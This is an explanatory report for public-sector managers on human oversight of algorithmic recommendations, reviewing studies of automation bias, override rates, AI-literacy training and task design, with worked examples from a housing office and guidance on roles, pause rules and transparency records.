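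That comparison fits the idea that the scandal made civil servants distrust algorithms. It is much weaker evidence about why they treated the two names differently. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also consider that civil servants may have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially in a survey run by a panel with government links. The participants were also about eight years older on average than those in the second study, and 71% had higher education, compared with 49%. Nobody had given the same test to civil servants before the scandal, so the scandal's effect remains a reasonable guess.

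Even if the guess is right, awareness did not make the civil servants neutral, because the gap between the two names was about as large as in the second study but in the other direction. One survey also cannot show how long such an effect lasts.

Court records give some evidence from real decisions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, where judges had to consider risk scores before deciding whom to detain until trial. The judges overrode low scores more often for black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

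#### Fair and discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with people who make comparable decisions at work (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or loan, 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals were paid according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done, so a bad choice could cost them money.

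About a third of the professionals decided without a model's advice. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told people which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two models equally often, but did not follow either very much. Even when the advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

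The AI's influence was weak but still changed who the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. A low rate of agreement with a system therefore does not prove that its biases are harmless.

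Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. Their figures only partly support this. People's stated preferences did affect their choices, but by about the same amount whether they had advice from a fair model, a generic one or none, so the advice neither reduced nor increased the effect of their prejudices.

#### Advice that confirms a hunch

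*Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested 124 Dutch police officers, who together answered 294 short scenarios. In one, robbers had fled from a cash machine, and the officer could wait for them near the motorway or at another place. Officers had told the researchers beforehand that such robbers nearly always leave by motorway. An invented AI system recommended one of the two places and sometimes gave a reason.

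Officers trusted the advice about 0.4 points more, on a scale from 1 to 7, when it matched their professional judgement. The reasons made no clear difference. Each extra point of trust went with about 28% higher odds of following the advice, though this result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045).

The link between trust and action is weaker than readers might infer from the paper's conclusion that officers "trust and follow" advice that confirms their judgement. An officer who chose the motorway when the system recommended it might have gone there anyway. Selten and colleagues had planned to include a group without advice but left it out of the analysis, so the published results do not show how often the advice changed a decision.

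Trusting advice that matches one's own judgement can also be reasonable. If an officer is usually right about escape routes and the system usually is too, their agreement makes the answer more likely to be correct. This reasoning fails when both learned from the same biased records. If caseworkers suspect people in one neighbourhood because past inspections took place there, and the model learned from those inspections, the model's agreement with the caseworkers adds no new evidence.

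#### Copying biased advice

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the University of Washington, found far stronger influence. Its 528 participants, recruited in the United States through an online research platform, had four minutes in each task to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two white men and two black, Asian or Hispanic men were about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was plainly unsuitable.

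Participants first chose without AI and then with recommendations that the researchers had made up. The researchers measured how often people chose more white than non-white candidates. For well-paid jobs the results were:

| Recommendations | Chose more white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 49% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% |
| Always favoured white candidates | 90% |
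| Moderately favoured non-white candidates | 25% |
| Always favoured non-white candidates | 9% |

The influence was about as strong in both directions, so it was not mainly selective adherence. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor were affected by some of them.

The 90% figure comes from choices between candidates who were about equally good, so following the advice did not mean choosing a worse one, and someone short of time could reasonably have used it to break a tie. A participant who saw the system recommend two white candidates for one job also had no way to know that it would do so every time. The harm comes from that pattern, which a person judging one shortlist can't see. The participants were not a sample of recruiters, and Wilson and colleagues call for studies with experienced professionals.

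### Why the findings differ

The experiments gave people very different reasons to disagree with the advice.

| Study | What people could set against the advice | Time and stakes | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | A written evaluation pointing to another teacher | Imaginary decision | 5–12% followed the score |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Applicants' details and their own preferences | Pay depended on an applicant they chose | About 55% chose the applicant the AI clearly favoured |
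| Selten and colleagues | Their own experience of similar crimes | Imaginary decision | Trusted advice more when it matched their judgement |
| Wilson and colleagues | Almost nothing, as the candidates were equally qualified | Four minutes per task, fixed pay | Up to about 90% favoured the same group as the AI |

The most convincing explanation for the gap between the first and last rows is that some people could see evidence against the recommendation and others had almost none. People who read that a teacher was doing well had a reason to ignore her low score, while people with four similar CVs had hardly any reason to prefer one over another. But the studies also differed in country, year, participants and type of advice, so comparing them cannot prove this explanation. The short time limit may have increased reliance on the recommendation in the American study, but the researchers did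 not test other limits.

Stakes alone explain little about whether people accept a recommendation. The hiring and banking professionals had money at risk and still ignored advice that would have earned them more.

Experience with a system may matter more. Automation bias is well documented in aviation and healthcare, where people use reliable equipment every day. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials may defer more to algorithms once they have worked with accurate ones for a while. According to Zerilli and colleagues, decades of research show that the problem grows as automation improves, and affects experts as much as novices. None of the four studies followed people over months of use.

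Caseworkers at the housing office may instead learn to dismiss flags quickly, including correct ones, because they find nothing wrong in about six of every seven flagged files.

#### What carries over to aid and benefits

None of the experiments used benefit claims or aid lists, so their percentages should not be applied to either, but the conditions in the table are more useful. An aid worker who has 500 similar households and money for 200 is in much the same position as the participants with equally qualified candidates. She has little basis for disagreeing with a ranking, so her list is likely to repeat its biases. Asking her to look harder at each household will not help much if the files contain nothing new. Somebody has to visit some of the households or check the ranking as a whole.

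A caseworker with payslips is in a situation closer to the school board's, and the Dutch results give some reason to expect that she will use them. Her task is still harder than that of the participants, who had the contrary evidence next to the score. She may have 40 more files to read that day, her manager may want savings, and the contrary evidence may be in a letter she has to request.

Professional loyalty probably carries over to public services. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the hiring and banking professionals, people saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A caseworker whose office rewards her for finding overpayments may accept a doubtful flag for the same reason.

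### What override rates can show

Managers often want to know how frequently staff reject the software's recommendations, because rejections are easy to count. The rate means little until someone checks whether the rejections were right. In this invented example, three caseworkers each receive 100 recommendations, 80 of them right and 20 wrong.

| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations rejected | 20 | 20 | 0 |
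| Wrong ones rejected | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| Right ones rejected | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| Correct final decisions | 96 | 68 | 80 |

Anna and Ben have the same override rate, but Anna corrects most of the software's mistakes, while Ben does no better than if he had picked 20 files to override at random. The office would make better decisions without Ben's oversight. Carla never overrides the software, so she corrects none of its mistakes, but a manager who took agreement as a sign that the software works would see no problem with her rate of zero.

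The EU institutions' data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight "meaningful" when active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" when it improves outcomes. Of the three, only Anna meets this standard. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* calls for continuous assessment of how well human control works, and warns that without such assessment, oversight could make things worse for the people affected.

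The right override rate also depends on how accurate the system is. In the housing office, where most flags are wrong, a good caseworker would reject most suspensions. If a system is right 99% of the time, a good overseer will rarely reject its advice. Setting a target rate would therefore be a mistake. Staff who have to reject 10% of recommendations can also meet the target by picking files at random.

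#### Checking the outcomes

The manager can't fill in the table from ordinary records, because when a caseworker closes a file, nobody finds out whether the claim was overpaid. She needs a random sample of the recommendations that staff accepted and another of those they rejected. An experienced reviewer should then decide each case without seeing the score or the first decision.

Small samples are good enough to judge the process but not to rank individual caseworkers. If the reviewer checks 50 rejected recommendations and disagrees with 10 of the rejections, the estimated error rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 34%. Because the interval is so wide, a caseworker with five mistakes in 50 may be no more accurate than a colleague with ten.

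A manager can use the same samples to check for selective adherence by taking the flags that the reviewer found to be wrong and comparing the share that staff rejected in each group. If staff rejected 90% of the wrong flags against one group and 60% of those against the other, the second group would be getting less protection. Overall rejection rates can differ between groups even when caseworkers make no mistakes. In the earlier example, 14% of flags were right for people with steady incomes and 25% for people with irregular ones, so caseworkers who made no mistakes would reject 86% of flags in the first group and 75% in the second. A manager who looked only at these rates might accuse them of bias against people with irregular incomes.

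Staff also need to see how decisions turn out. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they got no feedback on whether their own decisions or the AI's were right, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

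The written reasons also help reveal faults in the system, since the same reason on many files suggests a cause that the manager can fix.

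## Teaching data literacy and testing whether it works

Written reasons and feedback help staff learn from their own cases, but many organisations also send people on courses. A manager who pays for a course needs to know whether her caseworkers judge recommendations better afterwards. If the course worked, they will reject more of the wrong recommendations without rejecting more of the right ones.

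### Better judgement or more suspicion

Suppose David, another caseworker at the housing office, judges 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. He then takes a course on what can go wrong with algorithms and judges another 100 with the same mix. The last column shows how he might have done if the course had instead taught him to recognise errors.

| | Before any course | After a course that only makes him suspicious | After a course that improves his judgement |
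|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ones rejected, out of 20 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Right ones rejected, out of 80 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Correct final decisions | 80 | 74 | 84 |

Both courses raise the number of wrong recommendations he catches from 8 to 12, so an evaluation that counted only those catches would rate the courses equally. But the first course also makes him reject ten more right recommendations, so he makes six fewer correct decisions than before. That could be worth it if accepting a wrong recommendation were more than 2.5 times as bad as rejecting a right one (10 ÷ 4). Even then, the manager could probably have got the same result by telling him to be stricter.

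Psychologists use a measure called d′ ("d-prime") to separate the ability to tell right from wrong recommendations from a general readiness to reject:

d′ = z(share of wrong ones rejected) − z(share of right ones rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. David's d′ stays at 1.0 after the first course because he has only become more inclined to reject. After the second course it rises to 1.5.

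In practice, people often reject good advice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students who used ChatGPT for quiz problems, found that they ignored a correct suggestion and then answered wrongly more often than they followed an incorrect one.

### Experiments with lessons

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, measured how often pupils accepted wrong answers from ChatGPT and how often they rejected right ones. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The control text briefly introduced ChatGPT. The longer text, which took about four minutes to read, also explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. The pupils then saw eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT, and decided whether to use that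 answer. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong.

| | Control text | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The first difference could easily be due to chance, but the second is statistically significant (p = 0.025). If the same rates applied to David's 100 recommendations, readers of the control text would correctly accept or reject about 74 of them, and readers of the longer text about 61. The lesson looks even worse here than in the experiment because most of these recommendations are right, so suspicious readers have more chances to reject a correct one.

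The paper's title is stronger than a study of 36 pupils can justify. A rough 95% interval for the lesson's effect on the share of wrong answers pupils accepted runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13, so the lesson may have helped a good deal or made things worse. Puppart and Aru mention two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce over-reliance. In one, Chiang and Yin warned people that an AI system performs worse on data unlike its training data. A warning about a particular weakness may be more useful than a general introduction, because people then know when to be careful.

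The pupils also had to find the right answer after recognising bad advice. They rejected wrong answers 69 times but then found the right answer only 22 times. Similarly, a caseworker can correctly reject a suspension and then calculate the wrong payment.

Telling people to be sceptical has done no better. Peters and Scharlau had people classify images with AI advice that got worse during the experiment. Encouraging them to distrust the advice did not improve their performance and tended to lower it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from TRR 318, the research centre where Peters and Scharlau work.

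A longer and more practical course had more promising results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models work and fail, then practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, checking the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later, they and a control group solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and three of the prompts left out important information.

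Pupils who took the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group. They also accepted slightly fewer of the good prompts (74.4% compared with 79.2%), but that difference could be due to chance. When they accepted a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the control group. Their final answers scored an average of 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3 for the control group.

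This is closer to what a manager would want, but it does not yet prove better judgement. The workshop group scored higher than the control group at telling good prompts from poor ones (d′ of 0.53 against 0.28), but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers assigned whole classes, not individuals, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also had to leave out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. If those pupils were weaker, leaving them out would have made the workshop look more effective than it was. The test also asked pupils to judge prompts, which is a different task from judging a recommendation about somebody's rent.

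Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested whether a lesson could protect people from persuasion. Their tutorial, LLMimic, takes about 15 minutes. People act as a language model in training by predicting words, imitating sample answers and choosing the response that earns the higher reward. The researchers recruited 313 adults in the United States online and analysed 274, excluding those who failed attention checks or exceeded interaction limits. About half of the 274 had done the tutorial, and the rest had watched a video on the history of AI. A chatbot then asked each person for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated cause, or steered them towards a featured hotel.

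The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower among people who had done the tutorial. The share of people persuaded fell by less than that. If half the control group had been persuaded, for example, about 37% of the tutorial group would have been. The result is also only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and participants did not pay real money.

Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal, which matters more for an overseer. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to build a general resistance to both manipulation and legitimate requests. They see encouraging signs elsewhere, such as the tutorial group rating the hotel agent as more truthful. But these are opinions about the chatbot, and a donation request has no right answer against which to check people's judgment.

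### Warnings about errors and responsibility

An older experiment, *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), tested two instructions that organisations can give without running a course. In it, 93 people, nine in ten of them students, acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had to pick the best five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated everyone. The researchers had planted three errors in each set of ratings. Two applicants who lacked an essential requirement were rated too high, and one was rated too low because the software had not recognised an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' details.

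All participants learned how to use the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems make mistakes and that they should check all the relevant information. Another group read that the law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasons.

| | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
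| Correct choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of their decisions, out of five | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning made people check more on some measures and feel better about their decisions, but they did not choose significantly better applicants. Reminding people of their responsibility had no clear effect on anything measured except how responsible they felt. Making caseworkers sign a statement accepting responsibility for each decision may therefore not improve their checking.

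The experiment may have been too easy to reveal an effect on choices, because people with only the basic instructions already picked more than four of the five best applicants. Across all the groups, people who checked more chose better. But careful or able people probably do both, so this does not prove that making someone check more improves their choices.

The results of the four experiments described in detail above come from a total of 519 participants. None of the researchers set out to recruit officials or aid workers, and 152 of the participants were schoolchildren. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested civil servants in their third experiment but did not train them. Caseworkers know the benefit rules and have seen hundreds of files, so they might learn more from a lesson than pupils would, or they might keep to their old habits.

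### Changing the task

Managers can also change how staff receive a recommendation. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants in all. Eleven of the experiments were about healthcare, three about public administration and none about humanitarian aid.

#### Deciding first

The most relevant result comes from a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which 199 people chose substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some saw the AI's recommendation with a simple explanation or a statement of how certain it was. Others had to decide before seeing the recommendation, wait for it or ask for it. This second group accepted fewer wrong recommendations than the first, and the two groups did about equally well when the AI was right. A good course should produce the same pattern, but this experiment produced it without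 any teaching.

However, people liked these arrangements less and found them more tiring. Those who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most. Staff under pressure may avoid the extra step, for example by typing "unsure" as their initial opinion on every file.

Deciding first can also backfire. Cabitza and colleagues had 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists make diagnoses either before or after seeing an AI's advice. Doctors who saw the advice first were more accurate overall, but were misled more when it was wrong. Those who decided first sometimes stuck to their own mistakes when the advice differed, and sometimes trusted the AI too much later because its earlier advice had matched their diagnoses. The best order therefore depends on how often the software is right. In the housing office, where most flags are wrong, it makes sense for the caseworker to form her own view first. With a system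 that is right 99% of the time, the extra step might do more harm than good.

#### Time, explanations and sources

Cao and colleagues found that people with less time to make their final decision stayed closer to the AI's answer. However, more time alone may not improve judgement. In the Estonian experiment, pupils who took longer accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones.

Explanations of an AI's output help less than many designers expect. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment with 92 radiologists in which highlighting suspicious areas on breast scans improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the radiologists tended to find disease that wasn't there, probably because they concentrated on the highlighted areas. Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with AI help and found that explanations reduced over-reliance under some conditions.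 They argue that people use an explanation when it saves them effort on a hard task.

Sources seem more useful than explanations. In research that Welzel and Vincent summarise, explanations made people trust both right and wrong suggestions more, while sources helped them accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. A source gives the reader something to check, as a payslip does in a benefit file.

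In their review, Romeo and Conti conclude that software should prompt people to verify its advice. This is sensible, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. They cite Kupfer and colleagues for the claim that understanding AI's limits leads to better decisions, although people in that study who received a warning did not choose significantly better applicants.

Most of these methods also suit decisions better than writing. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that researchers have mainly tested them on choices with a correct answer, while people who write with AI want to work without interruption. An officer editing a situation report is unlikely to put up with a delay before every sentence. Checking a few important claims against their sources after drafting would interrupt the work less.

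None of the studies described here compared a course directly with a change to the task. Changes to the task have somewhat better evidence, and they affect everyone who uses the system, including staff who missed the course. But they can only help people use knowledge they already have. If a caseworker doesn't know that reporting dates are often mistyped, making her own decision before she sees the system's output won't lead her to check them.

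### What to teach

Several studies suggest that it helps to teach people about the subject of the decision as well as about AI. In a study described in Romeo and Conti's review, Dikmen and Burns gave some of 40 students judging loan applications extra information about lending, and those students relied less on wrong AI predictions. Kücking and colleagues found that nurses and doctors with training in wound care were less likely to agree with false AI advice about wounds. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that undergraduates who knew more about programming made better use of AI advice (a correlation of 0.37). The last two results are only associations, and people who choose extra training may be more careful anyway.

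General knowledge of AI has a less straightforward effect. Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 people on identifying aircraft with advice from an AI. People with very little knowledge of AI tended to avoid the advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those with the most knowledge had the best balance. If knowledge causes this pattern, an introductory course could move people from the first group into the second. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course.

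For the housing office, this is a reason to spend more of the course on late reports, irregular wages and common mistakes in its own files, and less on how neural networks work. An aid agency could similarly use its old household lists and flood forecasts.

Existing programmes, such as those of OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data and the Australian Public Service Commission, are broader than this because they serve many kinds of staff. InnovateUS trains public servants in the United States, and its 2026 report draws on more than 100,000 responses from learners. A programme that large can teach far more people than a small office could, but the office still has to add its own files and rules.

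### Attendance, confidence, knowledge and performance

Evaluators can measure four different things, which are easy to confuse.

| Measure | Example | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | 400 people finished the course | They may have learned nothing |
| Confidence | 90% feel able to question a score | They may be wrong about themselves |
| Knowledge | 80% can explain what a false positive is | They may not use it when 40 files are waiting |
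| Performance | Staff reject 12 of 20 wrong recommendations and 8 of 80 right ones | They may do worse months later or on real files |

Attendance is the easiest measure to record, and it can help an organisation show that it has taken its legal duty to support AI literacy seriously. Confidence is nearly as easy to measure, because it takes only a short questionnaire at the end of the course.

Several of the experiments above show that people's self-assessments can be poor predictors of what they do. In the French study, pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well they solved the problems. People who did the LLMimic tutorial rated their AI literacy higher, but these ratings did not explain why they were harder to persuade. In the Estonian study, pupils who read the longer text said they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use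 it wisely, but then rejected more of its correct answers.

People can become more confident while performing worse. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment that deliberately used a model that was usually wrong. People with access to the model answered 9% of the questions correctly, while people without it answered 27% correctly. Paying for correct answers raised the score of those with access only to 16%. Knowing more about AI may not prevent overconfidence. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that people with more AI literacy overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did.

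Self-reports still have some value. The undergraduates in the study could partly recognise when they had relied on AI too much (a correlation of 0.355). A questionnaire can also show that a course was dull or that people had no time to practise.

The InnovateUS responses are voluntary self-reports, so they are useful evidence of learners' experience but weak evidence that those learners catch more errors. With 100,000 responses, the margin of error from random sampling is only about 0.3 percentage points, but that margin doesn't account for differences between people who answer and people who don't. Suppose 30% of the people on a course fill in the questionnaire, and 90% of them say the course improved their work. If only half of the others would agree, the true figure for the whole course is 62%, but the survey would still give 90% even with ten times as many answers collected in the same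 way.

### A test with planted errors

The housing office could measure caseworkers' performance directly with copies of closed files. An experienced reviewer first determines the correct decision for each file. An analyst then prepares 50 files for each caseworker, 40 with a correct recommendation and 10 with a wrong one. The errors should resemble those that occur at work, such as a mistyped reporting date, the tax record of another person with the same name, or an average that hides two months without pay. Some of the correct recommendations should look odd, or staff could do well by rejecting anything unusual.

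The caseworkers judge the files in their normal working time, with the usual documents available. They give a reason for each decision, because someone can reject a wrong recommendation by luck. Whoever marks the answers should not know who has taken the course.

To find out whether the course caused any improvement, the manager can randomly assign half the staff to take it now and half to take it later. Both groups take the test before the first group's course and again after it, with new files the second time. If she tested only the people who had taken the course, she couldn't tell whether they improved because of the course or because they had taken the test before.

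The number of caseworkers needed depends on how much they differ in the share of wrong recommendations they catch. If that share has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the office needs about 25 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 40% to 60%. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take nearly 100 in each. An office with a dozen caseworkers would have to join with others, or use the test for practice and feedback without drawing conclusions about the course.

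The same test can compare training with a change to the task. The manager could split 100 caseworkers into four groups of 25. One group takes the course, one must record a first judgement before seeing each recommendation, one does both and one does neither. She can then see which change helps more and whether the two work better together.

A second test after about three months, taken without help from the trainer or any teaching software, would show whether the effect lasts. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that participants judged claims more accurately while an AI was helping them, but their accuracy without it fell over four weeks.

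An aid agency could run a similar test on summaries by giving staff reports with planted errors, such as a figure swapped with a neighbouring district's or a deleted "may". In either setting, the planted errors should stay out of live work, where a missed one could stop a real payment. Staff should also know that the test is meant to evaluate the course, because people who fear for their jobs may reject everything doubtful to be safe. Even then, they will probably be more alert than usual, so the test is likely to overestimate how many errors they catch at work.

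## Organising oversight: documents, expert review, authority and legal duties

A caseworker who catches every planted error in a test still sees only one file at a time. She cannot tell from those files whether the vendor tested the model on similar claims, or whether the law lets the office stop a payment because of a score. Nobody in the office knows all of this, so the organisation has to decide who is responsible for knowing each part and who can act on it.

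### Who needs to know what

In the housing office, a reasonable division would look like this.

| Role | Needs to know | Decides or advises on |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | What a flag means, which data errors are common, what the claimant's documents show | What to do with one file |
| Analyst | Where the labels came from, how many mistakes the model makes in each group, what has changed since the tests | Whether the figures support what people claim about the system |
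| Lawyer | The legal basis for using the data, what the office must explain, who holds the power to decide | Whether a use is lawful |
| Manager | The local base rate, the effect of each threshold, the workload, patterns in the written reasons | Threshold, staffing and temporary pauses |
| Senior official | How much harm each kind of mistake does, how good the evidence is, what would replace the system | Whether to start, continue or end it |

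The roles have to overlap a little, because a caseworker has to recognise when to ask for an analyst's help, even if she couldn't do the analysis herself. Suppose she finds mistyped reporting dates in three files. The analyst compares the dates with the scanned forms for all 1,140 flagged claims and finds 90 errors, 60 of which pushed a score over the threshold. The lawyer advises the office to correct the records and reconsider any payment it stopped because of the errors. If the caseworker had put the three mistyped dates down to chance, nobody else would have checked the rest.

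Knowledge can also get lost before it reaches senior officials, as the Robodebt warnings did before the proposal reached Cabinet. One precaution is to attach the lawyer's and analyst's signed, unedited opinions to any proposal, so that the senior official reads their words and not a manager's summary.

Many organisations cannot fill all five roles. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and other specialists about AI in UK public services, particularly services for children with special educational needs. They identified problems in local authorities, including an unprepared workforce and gaps in human accountability. The sample is too small to show how common these problems are. A council or small charity that cannot fill every role could share an analyst with its neighbours, but it still needs someone of its own who can act on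 the analyst's findings.

### Who may stop the system

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to override its decisions. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

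Advisers at a higher level can lack authority too. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

In the housing office, the caseworker should be able, without asking anyone's permission, to keep a payment going while she checks a file. Pausing the whole system is a bigger step, and a manager under pressure to save money may keep putting it off. A written rule on when to pause the system, agreed before launch, makes that delay harder.

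Suppose a reviewer compares 50 randomly chosen flags a month with the original documents, and the manager must pause all suspensions if five or more contain a wrong date. If 2% of all flags have this fault, the rule will trigger a pause in about one month in 300. If 20% have it, the rule will trigger a pause in 98% of months. At 10%, it will do so in 57% of months, so an office that could not accept that many errors would need a larger sample or a lower limit.

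The senior official should read what has changed before deciding when to restart. The office also needs a plan for the pause. It can continue paying rent while it investigates, but if an aid agency withdraws a faulty list of households, those households may get no food that week. The agency might agree in advance to use last month's list, or to give something to every household in the worst-hit villages.

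### Three minutes for each recommendation

Suppose a caseworker has six hours a day to review 120 recommendations, or three minutes for each. If she needs 30 seconds to open a file and a minute to write her reason, she has 90 seconds to read the letters and payslips and decide. A ten-minute call to one claimant takes as long as reviewing more than three files.

Suppose an office receives 120 automated recommendations a day and a caseworker has six hours a day to review them. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, she can do 30 a day. The office would need four caseworkers to review everything, and with only one, the backlog would grow by 90 files a day. If 20 of the recommendations are to stop a payment and the other 100 are to send a letter, she could spend 12 minutes on each of the 20 and 72 seconds on each of the rest.

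This is a sensible way to use her time, but the office shouldn't claim she reviews all 120. The EDPS recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume the process is automated and apply safeguards to match. Here that could mean making the letters harmless and easy to answer, and checking a sample of them thoroughly. But sampling usually finds a mistake after the letter has gone out, and it does nothing for people whose files nobody picks. The EDPS suggests sampling more often where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

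In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants preferred approaches with a clearer purpose, such as looking for mistakes the AI was prone to or making sure borderline students were graded fairly. They also wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for. The workshops explored what oversight felt like, so they are not evidence that these approaches catch more errors.

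The manager controls much of this workload by setting the threshold. In the earlier example, the middle threshold flags 1,140 claims. At 12 minutes per claim, one caseworker would need 38 working days to check them. The high threshold produces 296 flags, about ten days of work, but misses 60 more overpayments. A manager who keeps the middle threshold without providing the 38 days has in effect decided to let some flags go through unchecked.

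A second reviewer helps with the most serious decisions. If two people each miss 40 of 100 wrong recommendations, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 16 will get past both. In practice more will, because both people read the same incomplete file. The second reviewer is also more likely to repeat the first's mistakes if they can see what the first decided, so the two should judge separately when there is time. A second review of the 20 proposed suspensions would take another four hours a day.

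### Documents to ask for

A *datasheet* describes a dataset, including who made it and why, how they collected and cleaned it, and whom it covers. A *model card* describes a model's intended use, the data its makers tested it on and how well it performed for different groups. The people who write these documents know the data or the model well, but they may also want others to use it.

Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* is a questionnaire that federal departments fill in about an automated decision system. Their answers place the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements. The UK's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (ATRS) is a template for publishing how and why a public body uses an algorithmic tool.

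| Document | What the housing office could learn from one | What a reader could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | The labels are reviewers' findings, and clerks typed in the dates | Faults the writers don't know about, such as an online form that makes people invent an income |
| Model card | Error rates for each group, and whose claims were in the test | The share of flags that will be right locally, if the base rate is different |
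| Impact assessment | How serious the department thinks a wrong decision would be, and which safeguards it plans | Whether those safeguards work |
| ATRS record | The tool exists, what it is for and how it affects decisions | Changes to the tool since publication |

The most important thing for a manager to get from a vendor is probably the four counts of right and wrong decisions for each group, from a test on the office's own claims. The best time to ask is before signing the contract. One interviewee told Lyu and colleagues that councils are "at the mercy of vendors to an extent", because vendors do not always act on councils' feedback in good time.

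#### How complete the UK register is

The UK government first published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in November 2021 and made it mandatory across central government in 2024. By May 2025 there were 59 published records, 53 of them from the previous 12 months, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, put the total at 125 in spring 2026. By mid-June 2026, GOV.UK's *Document type* page showed 155 ATRS record pages in the site's search index, though these may not represent 155 separate tools.

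The number is a poor measure of coverage unless one also knows how many tools the public sector uses. The government aimed to publish records by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March 2025, and the OECD article reports that it did so. The target left out tools that departments had not identified or had adopted later, and tools used by the public bodies attached to departments. The mandate does not cover local councils, although they deliver most public services.

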